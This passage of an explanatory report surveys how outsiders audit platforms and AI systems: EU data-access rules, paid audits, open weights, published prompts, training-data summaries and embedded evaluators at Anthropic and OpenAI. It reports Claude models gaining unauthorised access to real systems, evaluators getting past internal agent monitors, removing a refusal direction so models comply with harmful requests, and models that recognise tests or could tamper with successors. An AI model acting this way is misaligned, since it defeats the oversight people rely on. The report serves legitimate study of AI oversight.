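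But the missing definition could also help researchers. A list fixed in 2022 would probably have left out prompts, which researchers can ask for under the open wording. Under the regulation, the catalogues also do not limit what researchers may request, and the coordinator decides on requests.

Researchers still have to describe data they have never seen, and Weller said the catalogues have been superficial so far. Published code helps because someone who has read X's 2025 code can ask for the "evergreen" table or the logs of political labels by name, provided they can connect that data to a systemic risk.

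### What has come of the first requests

By 19 May 2026 coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features.

Goanta and Iamnitchi filed one of these applications on the day the portal opened. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions.

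| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The researchers belong to a research organisation | Failed: the proof was in a language the Irish regulator does not use |
| They are independent of commercial interests | Failed: not enough explanation |
| They disclose their funding | Passed |
| They can keep the data secure and confidential | Failed: not enough proof |
| They need the data and the period requested | Failed: not enough justification |
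| The research serves the purposes in the Act | Passed |
| They will publish the results free of charge | Failed: not enough on how they would protect personal data |

The application never reached the stage where TikTok could object. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they prepared it like a grant proposal while the regulator treated it as a legal procedure. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. They also applied before much of the official guidance came out, so later applicants may do better.

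Their experience shows how much work the law leaves to researchers. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot on implementing Article 40, yet they could not satisfy the regulator that they worked at their universities. Teams with less legal support will probably struggle more. The Irish regulator also handles most of the EU's requests, and incomplete applications take up its time. MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), which surveyed 14 national coordinators between 3 June and 15 July, likewise reports that the Act's daily operation depends on national institutions and resources.

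In the keynote on 16 September 2026, Weller said that coordinators had not approved any application for non-public data. This seems to conflict with *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, in which Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote twelve days earlier that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. They probably meant a request for figures on how many people still visit websites after a search. AlgorithmWatch itself reported only that it had filed this request, in the first week of the new rules.

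No approval seems to have followed since September, though one may have gone unnoticed. Without an approval, platforms have no order to contest, so nobody has tested the trade-secret objection. No published study uses data obtained this way either. After almost a year, the known result was at least 49 applications, at least one refusal and no data. Sleeping Giants Brasil, by comparison, used X's published list and had its finding within a week.

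Even a successful request may not produce findings that others can check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect the contracts to bar researchers from sharing the data outside their team, so reviewers could not rerun the analysis. They suggest new forms of peer review for such work. Another team could apply for the same data, but it would have to go through the full procedure itself.

### Demands from regulators and prosecutors

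Public authorities have stronger powers than researchers. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about its ranking system and to preserve records of future changes to it. A regulator can therefore investigate why X designed a rule as it did, which outsiders can rarely determine. But regulators can use data obtained under Article 40 of the Act only to check compliance, and they have to take trade secrets into account, so the public may learn what they decided without seeing much of the evidence.

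French prosecutors asked X for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts for a criminal investigation into suspected manipulation of the algorithm. In July 2025 X announced that it had refused. It called the investigation politically motivated and objected that the experts who would examine the material were hostile to the company. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026.

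X's August 2026 release would meet only part of the request, because it contains neither the live model weights nor users' data. If the prosecutors' experts also had those, they could test whether X favoured particular accounts. X's complaint about those experts raises a fair question about who should run such a test, but X's answer would exclude everyone outside the company.

### The audits companies pay for

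Article 37 requires every designated company to have an independent organisation audit its compliance with the Act at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor and pays for the work. It must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and it cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will respond. Companies publish the reports but can remove confidential parts.

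These are external audits in Cen and Alur's terms. They are more independent than ordinary consulting work because the law fixes their scope and requires publication. But the company still pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again.

One case from 2026 suggests that auditors can resist that pressure. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), the auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The second rating also shows that a negative opinion does not by itself make a company change.

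It is weaker evidence that the audits examine systems in depth. Anyone can see whether a website checks its visitors' ages, so FTI did not need access to Pornhub's internal systems to reach its main finding. Checking a claim about how a ranking system or a language model behaves would be a harder test.

The 2026 documents do little to help outsiders judge such claims. Scott and Jahangir describe them as legalistic, long and hard to understand, and point out that they don't show whether companies keep users safe. The documents measure a company against the risks that the Act names. Some of this year's reports were not out by 1 December, so a more thorough audit may still appear.

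The companies' own risk assessments, published alongside the audits, have obvious gaps. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but without the total number of AI-generated videos on the platform, readers can't tell how many it missed. X is under investigation over sexualised images that Grok allegedly made of people without their consent, yet its assessment treats such images mainly as something users bring in from elsewhere. An auditor would learn more about this by giving Grok a few hundred prompts than by reviewing X's paperwork.

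### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The Act has no category for AI systems, but ChatGPT can search the web, and that function alone had 159.1 million users in the EU.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for annual audits, give researchers access to data and publish an archive of advertisements. The archive matters because OpenAI had just announced that advertisers could place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. The Commission and the Irish regulator will supervise OpenAI together,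 and the Irish regulator will decide on researchers' requests for data. A team that applied in early January might not get an answer until about the end of April.

Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the new duties to be most useful for studying how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. The examples in the delegated regulation suggest that researchers could ask for records of how often it cites each publisher and how many users click through. They could also request the results of tests OpenAI ran before changing how the system picks sources, or a log of changes to its moderation. These records would help show whether ChatGPT takes readers away from news sites or favours some outlets over others.

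Requests for the system prompt, the model weights or the training data would be much harder to win. None of them appears among the examples, and OpenAI could argue that releasing them would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. A request to run the same question through two versions of the model would face the same objection Meta raised, that it requires creating new data.

The right to public data is also awkward to apply to a chatbot. Anyone can see a public post on X, but ChatGPT shows each answer only to the person who asked. Researchers might argue that answers to their own questions are public data, and that OpenAI must let them send automated questions in bulk. If a regulator agreed, researchers would have black-box access that OpenAI could not withdraw at will.

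It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but answers many questions without doing so, and the decision does not appear to separate the two functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it does not, researchers could study which health websites ChatGPT cites but might have no right to data on the medical advice it gives without searching.

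## What do published AI models, prompts and training data let outsiders find?

Researchers can download some AI models and study them without anyone's permission, though they may never win a legal right to the model behind ChatGPT. A few companies also publish the prompts that steer their chatbots, and laws in the EU and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data.

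### What the model weights add

An auditor who tests a chatbot through its website may not be able to repeat the test, because the company can change the model between visits. An open-weight model stays the same on the auditor's own computer. If the auditor also fixes the model's random choices, it can repeat an answer, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so another team can check the test years later. Open weights also give the auditor white-box access, which makes it possible to read the model's internal activity or train it to stop refusing requests.

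The model weights also let an auditor calculate the exact probability of any answer, including one the model would rarely give. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They split books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. If that probability was above 50%, they counted the passage as memorised. This is a strict test because the probabilities of the 50 tokens are multiplied together, so they have to average about 98.6%.

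Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed the test for 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, compared with 4.4% for an earlier Meta model of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B passed for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data. Courts therefore cannot assume that a model has memorised every book to the same degree.

An auditor with only a chat window would have to prompt the model about a thousand times to catch a passage that it reproduces once in a thousand attempts. With the model weights, the auditor can compute that probability in one run.

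Chat access can still reveal a lot. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 77% of the same Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. They got only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. The low figure may mean that GPT-4.1 has memorised little of the book, or only that its refusals work well, and an auditor with the model's weights could tell which.

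Model weights also let an auditor test a model apart from the service around it. The security company CrowdStrike ran the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's own service and asked it to write programs, sometimes adding politically sensitive details irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that 19% of the programs had serious security flaws when the request contained no such details, compared with 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a movement banned in China, often after planning a full answer.

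On DeepSeek's website, a filter could have caused those refusals. CrowdStrike's tests had no such filter, so the behaviour came from the model itself. CrowdStrike explains the behaviour as a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but this is a guess, because it only counted outputs and did not examine the model's internal activity.

The same separation limits what these audits can establish about a product, because the hosted version may have extra prompts and filters or be a different model. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental, conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. The downloadable version later came 32nd.

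Outsiders also can't run such tests on the strongest models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights private. OpenAI and Google publish some smaller models, but outsiders can learn little about the companies' best systems from auditing these.

### Could publishing model weights help criminals?

The main objection to publishing model weights is that criminals can download them too. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. When they removed it, the models complied with harmful requests. Auditors need the weights to discover a weakness like this, but anyone else with the weights can then exploit it. The developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, or watch what they do with it.

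One reply is that a release matters only if it gives criminals something they don't already have. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" risk level. They also report that it might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

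That test is sensible, but if every developer uses it, each new model might be only slightly more dangerous than the last one released while the total danger keeps growing.

Developers can also remove dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the material, through up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

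The risk of misuse is a good reason not to publish the most capable models, but it doesn't justify denying auditors white-box access. Casper and colleagues argued in their earlier paper on black-box audits that companies could give auditors this access without releasing the model weights. Companies would then decide who gets access, a drawback that an open release avoids.

### Grok's published prompts

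On 14 May 2025 Grok started telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to CNBC Africa, it did so even when they asked about baseball salaries or cartoons. IT-Online reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. According to the news report *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were two of the few major AI companies to make their system prompts public.

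The next incident came less than two months later. According to PolitiFact, xAI added instructions to the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported users' complaints about the new wording. Grok was soon posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler.

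xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line late that day. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, a non-profit, pointed out the deletion and suggested that the line might have caused the posts, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. Outsiders could therefore see what xAI had added, roughly when it did so, and that it later removed the line.

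They could not establish that the line was to blame. xAI later said instead that an update to code feeding the bot had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. The Decoder reported that these instructions told Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI removed both the old code and the published line, so it was impossible to tell from Grok's later behaviour which had mattered more.

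If xAI's explanation is right, the live bot was following instructions that readers of the published prompt had no reason to think were active. Outsiders can sometimes trick a chatbot into revealing its prompt and compare that with the published one. A match is some evidence that the published text is real, but the chatbot may misquote its prompt, and the company can add text only for some users or conversations. xAI did not offer cryptographic proof that the published prompt was the one in use.

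Published prompts are still useful for experiments. The New York Times asked Grok political questions after successive prompt changes. According to The Decoder's summary, the updates up to 11 July moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but its answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left. Changing a prompt can therefore shift a model's political answers quickly, but how far they shift depends on the underlying model.

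A published prompt can also provide evidence against a suspicion. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder reported that the official prompt told Grok to find sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk's views. Without the published prompt, many people would probably have assumed that xAI had told Grok to look up his opinions. The programmer Simon Willison thought Grok probably did this because it "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the prompt. Willison (2025) found a new line on GitHub telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

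The prompts did not reveal how xAI decided on these changes. In their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked what checks the company had introduced after May to stop people from changing prompts without review. They also asked whether it had followed its usual process before the updates that went wrong.

### Abuse images in an open dataset

In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse.

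Thiel could not simply look through the images, because possessing such material is a crime. LAION had published scores estimating how likely each image was to be unsafe, which Thiel used to choose which links to check. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service then compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. Thiel also searched for images similar to the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results.

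This produced 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because fingerprints only identify images that are already known and many of the links no longer worked. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

No outsider could have made this discovery in a closed dataset. LAION's openness let it fix the problem, but also exposed it to a scandal that a company would have avoided by collecting the same images privately. A discovery about the dataset could not show what any particular model had learned, however, since developers often filter data before training.

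### Tracing an answer to its training text

Open training data can also help explain a model's answers. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its OLMo models with their training data, released a tool called OLMoTrace. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe how the tool works.

1. Before anyone uses the tool, it sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow. A computer can then look up any phrase almost as easily as a word in a dictionary.
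2. When the model gives an answer, the tool finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training text.
3. It keeps the most distinctive stretches and discards common phrases.
4. It shows the user documents that contain them.

The tool searches about 4.6 trillion tokens in an average of 4.5 seconds. A user who doubts one of the model's claims can check whether the same words came from an encyclopedia or a joke on a forum.

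A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues acknowledge. The absence of a match does not rule out a source either, because the model may have paraphrased it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that models can even produce a passage word for word that never appeared in their training data, by piecing together fragments.

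### What companies filed in the EU

Most developers keep their training data private, but the EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a summary of it on an official template. The duty began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq.

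Few companies were quick to publish summaries of their models' training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that AI Accountability Lab runs from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80, as well as 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab had found none.

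The table uses OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a good example of what companies file. OpenAI released the model in September 2026.

| What the template asks for | OpenAI's answer | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Very little, since the range has no upper limit |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | Not check for a particular page, because OpenAI does not give the version |
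| Name of the crawler, the program that collects web pages | GPTBot | Block it from a website, or look for its visits in the site's records |
| Most relevant websites crawled | Categories, such as legal and government resources | Not identify any site |
| Private datasets from third parties | "A diverse set of domains and contexts" | Nothing |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others | See which earlier models helped to train this one |

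In August the Dublin lab found that no company's summary named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summary would not help anyone check that claim. The lab also criticises phrases such as "may use", which leave readers unsure whether a company did something or only reserved the right to.

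The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. Small developers with open models, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got the best grades. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The grades measure how complete and clear a summary is, but the lab cannot check most of the statements against the data. The European Commission does not plan to audit the content, though it can act on complaints.

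The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the Office is also investigating whether companies have complied with the duty to publish summaries.

### California's shorter version

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires less. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. According to Shen and colleagues, an earlier version of the bill required "a description", but legislators weakened the wording after industry objections.

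OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It states that the data "may be protected by copyright" and that some may include personal information. Google also posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, but judged none specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

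OpenAI wrote in its California filing that it started collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary dates the crawled data from about March 2013, before the company existed. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either filing. The earlier date might refer to crawls by other organisations, or to when people published the pages. An outsider can spot the difference but cannot resolve it without seeing the data.

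xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it during the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The dispute then went to a federal appeals court, where the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief in July arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes it).

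Even an honest and complete summary would not tell novelists or photographers whether a model was trained on their work, which is the question they are most likely to ask. Shen and colleagues argue that answering it requires at least "membership access", a service that lets people submit a document and find out whether it is in the training data. No current law requires such a service. It would have to detect paraphrases and translations, which a search for exact wording would miss, and someone with access to the data would have to check that its answers were true.

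### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. Training data was one of the weakest areas. On average, the 13 companies earned only 15% of the points for describing basic properties of their data, such as its size and languages.

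Companies may not have become that much more secretive, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, so the researchers searched for public information about the other six. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

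The index is useful for comparing what companies disclose and finding subjects that nearly all of them avoid. For example, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model, so readers cannot tell how much of a high test score comes from memorization.

A company's score does not measure how well outsiders can audit its models. Releasing the model weights earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release model weights but averaged only 30 points, even though CrowdStrike's audit and the study of memorised books both relied on their models. The index also does not test whether a company's statements are true or its models are safe.

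A high score does not guarantee that a company meets its legal duties. IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the index, but AI Accountability Lab could not find EU training summaries for several of IBM's newer Granite models or for Writer's Palmyra X5 and X6.

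## What have outside evaluators learned inside frontier AI companies?

Outsiders can study an open-weight model as closely as they like, but they need the developer's permission to look inside the strongest models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let some evaluators see much more than they could through a chat window. Much of what the public has learned from this comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

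### What an auditor can do from the inside

An auditor with only black-box access has to guess which prompts will expose a fault. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that white-box access removes much of this guesswork, because the auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the model's answer and use the results to search automatically for a prompt that triggers a fault. Fine-tuning can also restore an ability that safety training only suppressed, and the model's internal activity can reveal knowledge missing from its answers.

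Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents and talk to staff. Auditors can use a developer's training methods, internal test results and records of past problems to decide where to look, which saves time and makes them less likely to test the wrong thing.

When Apollo Research wrote *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers usually got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, considers this inadequate. The paper points out that companies often use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could use that time to tamper with its successor. Whether anyone would notice depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders cannot assess by testing the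 model. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum but leave open when auditors need more and how to write standard procedures for each level. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has since proposed that a developer state what it believes about its models' safety and that evaluators working inside the company try to verify or refute those claims. An evaluator would need logs of internal use to test the claim that no model has tried to escape its controls during that use, and training records to test the claim that training did not reward such behaviour.

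### Security, cost and trade secrets

Companies have three main objections to giving this kind of access. The first is security, because each outsider with access to a model gives thieves another person to target. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator holding a copy of a frontier model would be a far more attractive target.

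But auditors don't need a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their tools on the company's servers through a controlled connection or work in a secure room on its premises, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to bring evaluators onto their premises.

The second objection is that a company's staff must spend time preparing records and answering questions. METR's largest assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's employees. That is a modest burden for a frontier company, though smaller developers might find it harder.

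Trade secrets are the third objection and the hardest to answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators this information and let them publish their reasoning and conclusions. This arrangement can justify giving outsiders extensive access, but the public must still rely on them for anything they cannot publish.

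### What the first reviews caught

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In February 2026, it rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low, based partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

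METR also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

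METR has also tried to get past the systems that monitor AI agents inside the companies. One of its staff spent three weeks on this at Anthropic, and another later spent three weeks at OpenAI with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This kind of test can give a clear answer with little data, because getting past a monitor once proves it has a weakness.

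In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, staff assembling material for METR's review noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Without METR's review, Anthropic might have taken longer to find the fourth incident.

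### The October review of misalignment risk

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test the models or search the company's records for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

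Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A safety argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

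The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led the evaluators to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers still depended on what Anthropic chose to include in its internal report. A year earlier, when reviewing another Anthropic report, METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to do so here, but a reviewer with only one document would have trouble detecting it.

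### The November assessment of research speed

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. This matters because a company whose models improve faster and faster has less time to make each one safe. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

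The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were close to 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The difference may arise because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

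Anthropic removed much of METR's other evidence that might have helped readers choose between these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table listing the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, such as estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

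Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor would like to know which methods had worked. Some of the redacted information was also open to several interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. The full evidence therefore might not settle the question, but outsiders can't check whether METR weighed it well.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety research and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, but it reported the change, so readers at least know the check is missing.

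### How much depends on the redacted evidence

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra used the published estimate to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
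2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. AI would therefore have to multiply labour by 4 to 9.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra settles on a multiplier of about 10.

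Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain. Under the assumptions behind the 2.5-to-3 estimate, the low end of METR's range, 1.3, would mean that AI multiplies labour by only 2 to 2.6 before the third step, while the high end, 3, would mean 16 to 25. Cotra also notes that METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI were redacted. If AI were responsible for much less of it, the multiplier would be smaller.

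METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it said that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

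The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Anthropic had said before METR published that it might soon meet the threshold, so METR's work may not have caused the change.

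### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. They can use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. In November OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

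The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with two of OpenAI's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
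| Access | Much like an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A few models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Company's control over publication | No veto, but can require some redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results on models used only internally |

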